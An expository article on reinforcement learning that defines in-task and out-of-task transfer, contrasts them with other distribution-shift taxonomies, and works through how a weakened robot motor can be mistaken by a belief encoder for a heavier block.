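# In-task and out-of-task distribution shift in reinforcement learning: when a factor held constant in training changes at test time

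## Reinforcement learning and the hidden factors of an environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score. Engineers use it, among other things, to train robot controllers, usually in a simulator and on many versions of one task. Some properties differ between versions, such as the weight of an object the robot has to lift, while others stay the same, such as the condition of the robot's motors. When the robot is put to work after training, either kind of property may have a new value. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) calls this in-task transfer if everything that was constant in training keeps its value, and out-of-task transfer if something that was constant has changed.

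Their example is a robot that learns to lift cubes. The training cubes come in many masses and sizes, and the actuators, the motors that turn commands into force, always work. The transfer is in-task if the robot later meets a cube with an unfamiliar combination of mass and size, and out-of-task if it has to lift with a broken actuator. The robot needs more force to lift a heavier cube, but with a broken actuator it may need to stop and hand control to a person.

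### Agents, states and rewards

The agent is the program that chooses what to do, and the environment is everything its choices affect. A robot's motors are part of the environment, because the agent only issues commands and physics determines how much force the motors produce.

The state s is a full description of the environment at one moment. In the cube task, it includes the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and of the cube. The agent picks an action a, and the transition function T(s' | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s'. A reward function assigns a number to each step. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated three-fingered robot, which Sontakke and colleagues later used for their experiments. An action in this simulation can be a torque for each of the robot's nine joints. The reward is the fraction of a goal region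 that the block fills. In a lifting task, the region is above the floor, so the reward is zero until the block begins to enter it. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and lasts at most ten seconds when there is one block.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many systems also reduce later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number below one, once for each step of delay. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard term "Markov decision process" for the states, actions, rewards, transitions and starting conditions together. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

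A real robot rarely has access to the full state. It receives an observation from its sensors, which leaves out some information. For example, a camera can show a cube's size but not its weight. When the agent receives observations instead of states, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A series of observations can often reveal what a single one doesn't. The standard way to combine them is to maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state, and update it with Bayes' rule after every action and observation.

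Suppose that half of all cubes are light and half are heavy, and that a gentle pull raises a light cube nine times in ten but a heavy one only once in ten. Before the first pull, the probability that the cube is heavy is 0.5. If the cube stays on the floor, that probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and after a second failed pull to about 0.99. An agent that has the exact belief can discard the history behind it and still act as well as possible, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", and working systems approximate it.

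### A family of environments

The weight of a cube is hidden, the agent cannot change it, and it stays the same for the whole episode. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the state into a controllable part, such as the cube's position, and a set of causal factors. A causal factor is a property of the environment, such as mass, gravity or motor strength, that the agent cannot set and that changes the results of its actions. Not every factor affects every action. For example, friction with the floor affects how far a push moves a cube but has no effect on a cube in the air.

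A list of values for all the causal factors, called the context and written c, specifies one environment. A contextual Markov decision process is the family of all these environments, together with a probability distribution over contexts. Each episode starts with a context drawn from that distribution, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The transition function becomes T(s' | s, a, c), so the same action in the same state can have different outcomes in different contexts. For any single c, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. If the observations do not include c, the whole family is equivalent to one large POMDP with c as part of its hidden state. The model also applies outside robotics. Kirk and colleagues apply it to medicine, where each patient is a context and responds differently to treatment. To study how well a policy generalizes, researchers train it on one set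 of contexts and test it on another.

This scheme covers motors as well as cubes. In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) lists motor torque, actuator wear and limb failure among the possible contexts, along with gravity and payload. Biedenkapp also objects to the convention that a context never changes within an episode, since wear builds up and batteries drain while a robot works, partly because of what the robot does. A motor that fails halfway through a lift breaks this convention, so the model fits best when the fault is present from the start of the episode.

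Every causal factor is either a varied factor, which took several values across the training environments, or a held-constant factor, which had the same value in all of them. For the cube robot, mass and size are varied factors. Actuator health, meaning how much of a commanded force or motion a motor or joint delivers, is held constant at full strength.

### Domain randomisation

One practical reason to train on a family of environments is that simulators are only approximate. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can score highly in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors and then fail on the hardware. One remedy is system identification, in which engineers measure the real robot and tune the simulator to match. Another is domain randomisation, in which they draw the simulator's settings at random during training so that the policy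 has to work under all of them.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) popularised the idea in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, with a network that locates objects in camera images. They trained it on crude simulated pictures with random textures, lights and camera positions. They reasoned that, with enough variety, the real world might look to the network like "just another variation". Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the same reasoning to physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Their robot arm learned to push a puck across a table in a simulator with 95 random parameters, including the mass of every link in the arm, the damping of every joint, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. Most of these were set at random at the start of each episode and stayed fixed until it ended, as a context does.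 Training maximised the expected return under each setting of the parameters, averaged over the designers' distribution of settings.

The method assumes that P(φ_real) > 0, as *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) puts it, where φ_real is the parameters of the real world and P is the distribution used in training. In other words, the real world has to be one of the worlds that training could have produced. For the cube robot, this assumption is reasonable for the cubes themselves, because a designer can guess their range without knowing which ones the robot will have to lift. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), domain randomisation remains the dominant response to the gap between simulation and reality.

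### Belief encoders

An agent that trains on many contexts and cannot tell them apart must use one behaviour for all of them. Biedenkapp gives a simple example in which no single behaviour works for every context. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ. If both contexts are equally likely, an agent that does not know the context can only guess. A single behaviour can work better when the contexts are cubes of different weights, though a pull that suits a heavy cube may still fling a light one into the air.

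Many agents therefore contain a belief encoder, a part that estimates the hidden varied factors from recent experience. In *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), the encoder is a recurrent neural network, a network with an internal memory, which takes in the states, actions and rewards of the episode so far, one step at a time. After each step it outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, m, that represents the current environment. The policy receives this distribution along with the state, so it can change its behavior as the estimate becomes more certain.

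The encoder learns what the numbers in m mean during training; no one specifies it in advance. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode from m and the actions, including steps that the encoder has not yet received. The encoder does well on this objective only if m captures whatever makes one training environment behave differently from another. A penalty term discourages each new estimate from moving far from the previous one unless the predictions improve enough to outweigh the penalty. After training, the decoder is no longer used, and the weights of the encoder and the policy stay fixed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes all learning from then on as changes in the estimate. In the cube task, a pull or two might be enough to move the estimate towards "heavy".

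Other designs handle the estimate differently. Peng and colleagues' policy uses a memory of past states and actions instead of a separate estimate. Rapid motor adaptation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, trains its encoder with the simulator's true parameters, which are available only in simulation. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, train the encoder and policy together, so that the estimate keeps what matters for the policy's behaviour and can leave out the rest.

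An encoder of any design learns to represent differences that occurred in training. The training cubes behaved differently because they varied in mass and size. Actuator health stayed constant, so representing it would not have reduced the encoder's prediction error.

### Setting a factor from outside

Causal reasoning distinguishes observing a quantity's value from setting it. The notation do(h = v) means that an outside intervention sets the factor h to the value v. Suppose that heavy cubes in a warehouse tend to be large. Learning that a cube is heavy then makes it more likely that the cube is large. But setting its mass, do(mass = 2 kg), by hiding a lump of lead inside it does not change its size.

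With this notation Sontakke and colleagues can state when h counts as a causal factor. Take a fixed sequence of actions a and compare the observations o that follow under two settings, v and v'. The factor is causal if the probabilities differ:

p(o | do(h = v), a) ≠ p(o | do(h = v'), a)

They also require that some sequence of actions sort the results into clearly separate groups. For mass, grasping each cube and lifting it with a fixed force works, because the lighter cubes rise and the heavier ones stay on the floor.

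A simulator's user can intervene on an environment by setting its factors directly. In *CausalWorld*, for example, do(floor_color='white', block_size=0.065) creates a world with those values. Ahmed and colleagues note that drawing such values at random whenever an episode restarts is the same as domain randomisation. The agent can pull harder or let go, but as Sontakke and colleagues stress in *Causal Curiosity*, it can only act inside its environments and has no access to the mechanism that generates them. A motor fault is also an intervention, for example do(actuator health = 0.5), but no designer chose it and the agent is not told about it.

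### Why some factor always stays fixed

Even a careful designer cannot remove every held-constant factor by randomising the environment. The first obstacle is that a designer can vary only what the simulator offers as a setting. *World Models* (2026) points out that randomisation changes numbers inside a physics engine whose structure stays the same. If the engine models every body as perfectly rigid, no choice of masses and frictions will make anything bend.

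This problem is worse for motors than for cubes. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly and in exact proportion. Real motors lag and have dead zones, and heat and wear change how they perform. Even a healthy motor's maximum torque drops when the battery voltage sags, and simulators rarely model batteries. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues had already listed wear and loose gears among the effects that simulators miss. Researchers therefore often train with fully healthy actuators by default, without consciously choosing to.

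Researchers hold other factors fixed deliberately. Tobin and colleagues kept the table height constant because they wanted to locate objects from a single uncalibrated camera, and a known height made the problem two-dimensional. Peng and colleagues varied the height of their table. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also did so, as one of five randomised components: background, distracting objects, camera position, lighting and table height. It did not include the condition of the motors. The same factor can therefore be held constant in one project's training run and varied in another's.

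Even a toy system has more factors than its designers vary. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied a simulated pendulum with two unknowns, the mass of the bob and the length of the rod. Gravity, the time step, the torque limit and the speed limit stayed fixed. They caution that the main errors on real hardware come from factors such as unmodelled friction, loose gears and delays, which no adjustment of mass and length can remove. Broad training also has a drawback, since in their tests a policy trained on the whole plausible range was mediocre on any particular pendulum.

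Some factors stay constant in training because the designer chose not to vary them, and others because nobody thought of them. Peng and colleagues observe that any chosen set of parameters rests on structural assumptions about the system, which may not hold in reality. A designer who has read about motor faults can add actuator health to the varied factors, but this alone does not expose the agent to a bent link or a delayed signal during training.

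## The distinction between in-task and out-of-task transfer

Sontakke and colleagues distinguish precisely between in-task and out-of-task transfer by defining both terms, along with the term "causal factor".

### The three definitions

For the first definition, Sontakke and colleagues assume some measure of distance d between two observation sequences, o and o', and a minimum margin ε (epsilon), which is greater than zero. A property h belongs to H, the set of causal factors, if it meets two conditions. One is the inequality given earlier. The other puts a number on the demand for clearly separate groups: some sequence of actions must sort the results into groups C₁, …, Cₘ that lie more than ε apart. For any two different groups Cₐ and C_b,

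min { d(o, o') : o in Cₐ, o' in C_b } > ε

Each group corresponds to a coarse value of the factor, such as "light" or "heavy" when the robot lifts every cube with the same force. Lifting with that force cannot distinguish between two cubes that are both too heavy to move.

Within H, the varied factors form the set H' and the held-constant factors the set H − H'. The agent trains on a family of environments P and then goes into a new environment p'. Write h(P) for the training value of a held-constant factor, and h(p') for its value in the new environment. The remaining two definitions are then:

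- In-task transfer: h(p') = h(P) for every h in H − H'.
- Out-of-task transfer: h(p') ≠ h(P) for at least one h in H − H'.

Every transfer is therefore either in-task or out-of-task, and a change in just one of the factors held constant in training is enough to make it out-of-task. Neither formula places any condition on the factors that varied in training.

Suppose the training cubes weigh 1, 2 or 4 kg and come in two sizes, and every 4 kg cube is large. Transfer to a small 4 kg cube or a 3 kg cube is in-task. If one motor drops to half strength, the transfer is out-of-task, even if the robot is lifting a cube it lifted in training.

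Whether a change is in-task or out-of-task depends on the training as much as on the new environment. Sontakke and colleagues give the example of an agent that trained on blocks of many masses but only one size. For this agent, a block of a new size is out-of-task. In their experiments, the mass of a block is varied in some runs and held constant in others. The held-constant factors also include the damping of the robot's motors and the rate at which its sensors report. A change can be out-of-task even if nothing is broken, as with a heavier block, and a weak motor is in-task if the designers trained with weak motors. If they trained in only one environment, H' is empty and every change to a causal factor is out-of-task.

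### A cube a hundred times too heavy

Now suppose the robot meets a 400 kg cube. Its motors are healthy and no other factor held constant in training has changed, so the transfer is in-task. But the robot cannot lift the cube, and it should stop and call a person, as it would with a broken motor. A transfer can therefore be in-task even when the agent cannot cope with it.

The detection method in the same paper compares a new environment with the training environments that have the most similar belief-encoder representations. It assumes that an in-task environment will behave much like them, which the definition does not require. This assumption is reasonable for a 3 kg cube, but no training environment behaves like one with a 400 kg cube, which will not move under a push that slides a 4 kg cube across the floor. The method could therefore report the 400 kg cube as out-of-task, which is a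 sensible result even though the definition counts it as in-task.

### Dividing the world into factors

The definitions assume a given list of factors, and the same transfer can be in-task under one list and out-of-task under another. Suppose that the first three of the robot's nine joints sometimes fail during training, and the fourth fails afterward. If the designer lists "joint health" as a single factor, the failure can count as a new value of a factor that varied in training, so the transfer is in-task. If the designer lists each joint's health separately, the transfer is out-of-task because the fourth joint was always healthy in training.

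The problem remains even when two lists of factors describe exactly the same set of environments. Suppose a healthy robot can pull upwards with a force of 80 newtons and trains on cubes of 1, 2 and 4 kg, so its available force is 80, 40 and 20 newtons per kilogram. After training, its strength falls by half and it meets a 2 kg cube. If the factors are mass and actuator health, which was constant in training, the transfer is out-of-task. But a designer could also describe each environment by its mass and the available force per kilogram, since these two numbers determine actuator health. The new environment then has a mass of 2 kg and a force of 20 newtons per kilogram. Both factors varied in training and both values occurred, though never together, so the transfer is in-task.

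Sontakke and colleagues assume that causal factors are independent, each acting through its own mechanism, which helps here. Force per kilogram doesn't meet this assumption because it changes with a cube's mass, unless someone adjusts the motors to compensate. The assumption also favours treating each joint as a separate factor, since one joint can fail while the others still work. It helps less when one battery powers every motor and they all weaken together.

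A designer can also leave a factor off the list. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) trained agents with random noise that was unrelated from one time step to the next. During testing, they made the noise at each step depend on earlier noise, without changing its overall strength. Nothing changes on a list that includes only the noise's strength, so the test counts as an out-of-task transfer only if the designer also listed the noise's correlation over time. Nasvytis and colleagues give dust on a camera lens as an example of correlated noise, because it causes the same error again and again.

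Some training environments come without a list of factors. Many benchmarks generate each game level from a random seed, and researchers can choose the seed but not the level's individual properties. Kirk and colleagues note that testing generalisation along one factor then takes considerable work, either to label the levels or to take the generator apart. Researchers can't apply the definitions of Sontakke and colleagues to such a benchmark until someone does that work.

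### Changes that make no difference

A factor held constant in training can change without affecting the task. If the robot sees through a camera, the colour of the floor is a causal factor because it changes the observations. Repainting the floor is therefore an out-of-task change, even if the robot lifts cubes as well as before. The colour is not a causal factor if the robot receives only the positions of its joints and the cube.

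The definition of out-of-task transfer has no tolerance either. If a motor has 99 per cent of its training strength, that strength is a new value, so the transfer is out-of-task. Since no real motor exactly matches its simulated counterpart, every move from a simulator to a real robot would be out-of-task. The definition could be read more loosely by using the groups from the definition of a causal factor, so that two strengths count as the same value if no sequence of actions can make their results differ by more than ε. Sontakke and colleagues do not state this reading, but the definition needs something like it to be useful outside a simulator.

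Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, reserve the term "out-of-distribution" for severe changes. For minor changes, they altered body masses and the agent's actions by 1 per cent, or applied a weak outside force, in four simulated tasks. The average reward fell by at most 1 per cent, and they argue that nobody should expect a detector to raise an alarm over such changes. Their severe changes reached 100 per cent of the original value, but in one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the average reward fell by only 2 per cent because the agent corrected for them. They acknowledge that the boundary between minor and severe is not always clear, and that an environment can change drastically without affecting the reward.

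Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can you trust your Agent?* that a safety monitor should not step in when the environment has changed slightly but the agent can still do its job, and that an unfamiliar situation does not necessarily lead to a harmful decision. An out-of-task verdict alone is therefore a poor reason to stop a robot.

The causal selector function in Sontakke and colleagues' framework could narrow the definition. It picks out the factors that affect a particular action in a particular state. When someone throws an object upwards from the ground, for example, it selects gravity. A narrower definition could count a changed factor only if it affects a step that the agent needs for its task. New friction on the floor would then count for a robot that pushes cubes but not for one that only lifts them. However, whether a factor counted would depend on the agent's policy.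 If the policy seldom used the fourth joint, a fault there would seem irrelevant until the agent needed that joint.

### Changes that no action can reveal

A hairline crack in a gear may not change how the gear moves. If no sequence of actions can make the crack change the observations by more than ε, the crack does not count as a causal factor, and the transfer remains in-task. The definition thus excludes every change that the agent could not discover by acting. This keeps the detection problem solvable, but it means that the existence of a revealing experiment is assumed rather than shown. In practice, the experiment may take too long or be too risky to try with a damaged arm.

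What counts as a factor therefore depends on the robot's sensors. If engineers add a microphone that picks up the sound of the crack, the crack may become a causal factor even though the gear has not changed. A longer experiment or a smaller ε can have the same effect.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a change that an agent can detect only by moving. The agent starts on the left side of a space with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later the probability falls to 0.3, but the camera now mirrors the image. The agent still sees "left" at the start with probability 0.7, so its first observations follow the same distribution as before. The state of the camera still qualifies as a causal factor because the image shifts the wrong way once the agent moves.

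The margin ε is also hard to apply to factors that vary continuously. If cube masses vary this way, cubes just either side of any dividing line behave almost alike. Even the lifting test doesn't separate them sharply, because a cube barely light enough to lift rises very slowly. The definition therefore works best for a few well-spaced values. Sontakke and colleagues also require a "unique" sequence of actions, which is too strict if taken literally, since a slightly slower lift would usually separate the cubes too.

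### Interpolation and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues classify transfers by where the new values lie in relation to the training values. In one of their examples, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent never meets low friction and low gravity together. They distinguish three cases:

- Interpolation: the new environment lies within the training set, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 1.
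- Combinatorial interpolation: each value occurred in training but the combination did not, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 0.9.
- Extrapolation: at least one value lies outside its training range, such as friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5.

They also describe combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as the convex hull of the training points. In this example the two descriptions give different results. The hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5, so the point (0.5, 0.9), whose values add up to 1.4, lies outside it. Checking each value separately fits their examples better.

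A factor held constant in training has a training range of a single point, so any new value lies outside it. Out-of-task transfer is therefore always extrapolation. In-task transfer can be extrapolation, as with the 400 kg cube, or combinatorial interpolation, as with the small 4 kg cube. Sontakke and colleagues do not distinguish between these two kinds of in-task transfer.

Kirk and colleagues also separate ordered factors from unordered ones. Mass is ordered, and so is the health of a single joint, which runs from zero to full strength. Which joint has failed is unordered, because a fault in joint four is not halfway between faults in joints three and five. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to a new value of an unordered factor as the hardest kind of generalisation. This makes the disagreement about joint health less serious. If a designer lists joint health as one varied factor,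 a fault in a new joint is in-task but still in the hardest category. If the designer lists each joint separately, the fault is extrapolation from a single training value, and they expect a wider training range to make extrapolation easier.

### Sensory and semantic anomalies

Researchers who build detectors usually divide changes into sensory and semantic anomalies instead. Nasvytis and colleagues define a sensory anomaly as a change to the agent's observations that leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged, such as camera noise, and a semantic anomaly as a change to the transition function, such as a change in gravity. *DEEDEE* (2025), a paper on fast detection methods, uses the same division.

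Under the definition in Haider and colleagues' 2023 paper, a weak motor is a semantic anomaly. They argue that altering an action before it takes effect changes the dynamics, and one of their test changes multiplies every action by a constant, much as a motor at half strength would. They also treat a change in the mass of the robot's body as semantic. By the same reasoning, a cube of a new mass is semantic, so a heavy cube and a weak motor fall into the same class. Their definition compares the new environment with a single training environment, so it does not cover a factor that the agent has learned to handle at many values.

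Sontakke and colleagues, on the other hand, put a weak motor and a slow sensor in the same class if motor strength and sensor speed were both constant in training. The sensory and semantic labels are more useful to an engineer deciding whether to repair the camera or the arm, but one who wants to know which changes the agent had a chance to learn about needs the in-task and out-of-task labels.

The terms "sensory" and "semantic" come from supervised learning, where a system learns to predict a label y from an input x. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while p(y | x) stays the same, as when a vision system trained on daytime images has to work at night. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes. Hodge and colleagues and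 Nasvytis and colleagues both compare sensory anomalies to covariate shift, but the comparison is loose because reinforcement learning has no labels.

One way to make the distinction exact is to let x be the current state and action, and y the next state. A weak motor then changes p(y | x), because the same command in the same state has a different result. But if x also includes the motor's strength, p(y | x) stays the same, because the physics has not changed. Only the distribution of x changes, from full strength to half strength, so the fault is now a covariate shift. What the shift is called therefore depends on which variables x includes. In both descriptions, all the training data come from motors at full strength.

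Wibowo and colleagues classify changes more finely, by which of five components they affect: the starting state, the observations, how the policy runs, the transition dynamics or the reward rule. They also record whether a change happens between training and deployment or while the agent is working. They treat noise on an action as a change in the transition dynamics because it enters after the agent has chosen the action. The same reasoning applies to a weak motor.

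Two of the five components don't fit clearly into the definitions of Sontakke and colleagues. Running the policy on a chip with lower numerical precision can change the agent's choices, but the chip's precision is not a property of the environment. A new reward rule does belong to the environment, but it isn't a causal factor if it leaves the observations unchanged. For example, if an operator moved the goal region without changing what the robot observes, the transfer would still be in-task.

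### Out-of-variable generalisation

Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, study a problem with a similar name but a different cause. Out-of-variable generalisation is needed when no single training setting contained all the variables in the new setting. This can happen even when the underlying distribution has not shifted.

Their example has two medical laboratories. Laboratory A records patients' lifestyles, blood tests and diseases. Laboratory B records blood tests and genomes but not diseases, and wants to predict disease from the data it has. Nobody has observed blood tests, genomes and diseases together.

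A simplified version shows the difficulty. Let the severity of a disease be

Y = X + βG + noise

where X is a blood test, G is a genetic score that averages zero and is unrelated to X, and β is the unknown strength of the genetic effect. Laboratory A does not measure G. Among its patients with a given blood test x, the average severity is x, whatever the value of β. Its average results therefore cannot tell laboratory B how to use the genetic score. Guo and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Even if laboratory B requires its predictor to agree with laboratory A's on average for every blood test, infinitely many predictors remain, and some of them are as far apart as one likes.

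Guo and colleagues also found a partial solution. They show that, under suitable assumptions, prediction errors can be used to work out how strongly an outcome depends on an unmeasured cause. Laboratory A's patients differed in their genes, even though nobody measured the difference, so the genetic effect is present in the errors of laboratory A's predictions, which equal βG + noise. If the noise is symmetric, has mean zero and is independent of G, the average of the cubed errors equals β³ times the average of G³. Laboratory B can calculate the average of G³ from its own records, and if this is not zero, the two laboratories together can recover β.

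This solution fails for a held-constant factor. Suppose that the height a cube reaches under a fixed command is approximately

height = u + a × mass + b × health

and that actuator health equals 1 throughout training. The training data determine a, because mass varied. They determine only the sum u + b, because health never did. Any value of b fits equally well if u changes to match, so the data do not settle what happens at half strength. Nor do the errors help, since a constant adds no variation to them. The genetic score varied but nobody measured it, whereas actuator health did not vary at all.

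Either problem can therefore occur without the other. If the robot gets a scale it lacked in training but lifts the same cubes with the same motors, it has an out-of-variable problem but no out-of-task transfer. If it always had a motor-strength sensor, which read 100 per cent throughout training, a reading of 50 per cent at test time is out-of-task but not out-of-variable.

The table classifies six changes under each scheme. The robot trained on cubes of 1, 2 and 4 kg, with healthy motors and a clear camera. "Covariate shift" here means that the agent receives different inputs but the transition function, defined without the hidden factors as inputs, stays the same. The motor and camera entries assume that the designer listed both as factors.

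| Change after training | In-task or out-of-task | Position of the new values | Sensory or semantic | Covariate shift | Out-of-variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4 kg cube, when all 4 kg training cubes were large | In-task | Combinatorial interpolation | Semantic | No | No |
| Cube of 400 kg | In-task | Extrapolation | Semantic | No | No |
| Motor at half strength | Out-of-task | Extrapolation | Semantic | No | No |
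| Blurred camera | Out-of-task | Extrapolation | Sensory | Yes | No |
| Familiar cube in an unfamiliar starting place | In-task, if the place is part of the state | Extrapolation, if the place is part of the context | Neither | Yes | No |
| Familiar cubes, with a new scale that reads their weight | In-task | Interpolation | Sensory, if taken literally | No change in the underlying distribution | Yes |

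### Adding a range condition

The 400 kg cube and the weak motor differ only in the in-task and out-of-task column. This distinction can be useful because training on cubes of several masses gives the agent evidence about a, the effect of mass in the equation for the cube's height. The agent may misjudge a 400 kg cube badly, but it can at least learn from the data that heavier cubes rise less. The data contain no such trend for actuator health. The remedies also differ. A designer can prepare the agent for heavier cubes by widening an existing range, but has to add a new setting to the simulator before the agent can learn about weak motors.

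The distinction concerns what the training data contain, but an agent may have other sources of knowledge. For example, an engineer who knows how force depends on motor strength can supply the missing value of b. Kirk and colleagues expect that, to extrapolate well, an agent will need prior knowledge, built-in assumptions or adaptation after deployment.

What the definition mainly lacks is a limit on the varied factors, and safety engineering offers a model for one. Hodge and colleagues describe the operational design domain, a statement of the conditions under which a system has to work safely, with explicit bounds such as a maximum wind speed. In their 2024 paper, Haider and colleagues make writing this statement the first step in building a detector, before anyone chooses a method or an alarm threshold. Applied to the cube robot, the idea gives two conditions:

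- Every varied factor h lies in a stated range R_h.
- Every held-constant factor h stays within a stated tolerance δ_h of its training value.

If the range is 1 to 4 kg and the tolerance for actuator health is 2 per cent, the 400 kg cube breaks the range condition. The motor at half strength breaks the tolerance condition, but a motor at 99 per cent strength meets it. It makes sense to name the two kinds of failure separately, as "in-task but out of range" and "out-of-task", because they call for different changes to the training.

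Setting a separate range for each factor still allows combinations that never occurred in training, such as the small 4 kg cube. To exclude them, a designer can instead specify a region of permitted combinations. Even then, the bounds describe where the agent is supposed to work, which may include conditions it hasn't learned to handle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that belongs to a car's stated domain but is so rare in the training images that the car's software never learns to recognise it. Bounds also don't restrict a factor that is missing from the designer's list.

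Applying either version of the definition requires the true values of the factors. The user of a simulator can look them up, but an agent has only its observations. Working out from such data which component has changed is an open problem, according to Wibowo and colleagues. For example, if the cube robot fails to lift a cube, the cube may be heavy or the motor may be weak.

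## How a fault can pass for a familiar condition

A heavy block and a weak motor can slow a robot's arm by the same amount. An agent trained with heavy blocks but never a weak motor will respond to a weak motor as if the block were heavy, and further readings of the same kind will make it more certain that the block is heavy.

### An arm and a block

Suppose a robot arm with an effective mass of 1 kg pushes a block of mass m across a frictionless table. The controller commands a force of 6 newtons, and the motor delivers a fraction k of it. A healthy motor has k = 1 and a motor at half strength has k = 0.5. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, represent a weakened joint in the same way, by multiplying its command by a number between 0 and 1. The acceleration is

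6k / (1 + m)

A healthy motor pushing a 2 kg block produces an acceleration of 6/3 = 2 m/s². A half-strength motor pushing a 0.5 kg block produces the same acceleration, 3/1.5 = 2 m/s². Every other combination of block mass m and motor strength k in which m = 3k − 1 does too, such as a 1 kg block with a motor at two-thirds strength.

The two cases differ once the arm puts the block down and moves on its own. It then accelerates at 6 m/s² with the healthy motor and at 3 m/s² with the weak one. While the arm holds the block, doubling the command doesn't separate the cases, because it doubles both accelerations. Lifting the block straight up doesn't either, because gravity subtracts 9.8 m/s² from both.

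The log-likelihood ratio measures how well a reading separates two explanations. It is the logarithm of the reading's probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the sensor's noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the two explanations predict readings of μ₁ and μ₂, the expected ratio in favour of the true explanation is

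(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²)

If σ is 0.5 m/s², one reading from the empty arm provides 3² / (2 × 0.5²) = 18 nats of evidence on average, or odds of about 66 million to one. Readings from the loaded arm provide no evidence, even if there are a thousand of them.

| Action | Healthy motor, 2 kg block | Half-strength motor, 0.5 kg block | Expected evidence per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block with 6 N | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 0 nats |
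| Push the block with 12 N | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 0 nats |
| Push with 6 N after adding a known 1 kg weight | 1.5 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² | 0.18 nats |
| Move the empty arm with 6 N | 6 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 18 nats |

The empty-arm test works only because the engineers know the arm's mass. If they didn't, a healthy 2 kg arm with a 1 kg block would fit the measurements just as well, since it too accelerates at 2 m/s² loaded and 3 m/s² empty. *Trajectory Synthesis for Fisher Information Maximization* (2017) gives a similar case, a two-link pendulum on a cart with frictionless joints, where no movement lets an engineer estimate the two link masses separately. For robots in general, according to *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017), only certain combinations of the mass parameters affect the measured forces, and how many of them an engineer can recover also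 depends on the movements in the data. A better movement therefore resolves some ambiguities but not others.

An object's mass and friction can be hard to tell apart in the same way. Song and Boularias (2020), in *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties*, had a robot poke unfamiliar objects on a table to estimate these properties. When an object moves slowly, its motion depends almost entirely on the product of mass and friction. If the friction force is 98 N, a mass of 1 kg with 98 N of friction per kilogram fits the data as well as 98 kg with 1 N per kilogram. An earlier algorithm could return either pair as its single answer. Song and Boularias instead keep many candidate pairs and give each a probability.

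### What a belief encoder concludes

Suppose the agent trained with a healthy motor on blocks of 1, 2 and 4 kg, which accelerate at 3, 2 and 1.2 m/s² under a 6 N push. After training, the motor drops to half strength and the arm pushes a 0.5 kg block. The readings cluster around 2 m/s², the acceleration of the 2 kg block in training.

If ten readings average 2 m/s², an ideal Bayesian encoder that begins with equal probabilities for the three masses will assign a probability of about 99.9997 per cent to 2 kg. A real 2 kg block and a healthy motor would have produced the same figure. The encoder has no hypothesis in which k is 0.5, and the 2 kg hypothesis fits the readings too well to leave any prediction error that would suggest one is missing.

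Real encoders are neural networks that only approximate Bayes' rule. The approximation doesn't matter here, because a network that receives the same readings and commands as it would with a 2 kg block has to give the same output. When the inputs match less closely, the output is harder to predict. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* that encoder-based agents learn their whole method of adapting from the training tasks, so it isn't guaranteed to work well on unfamiliar ones.

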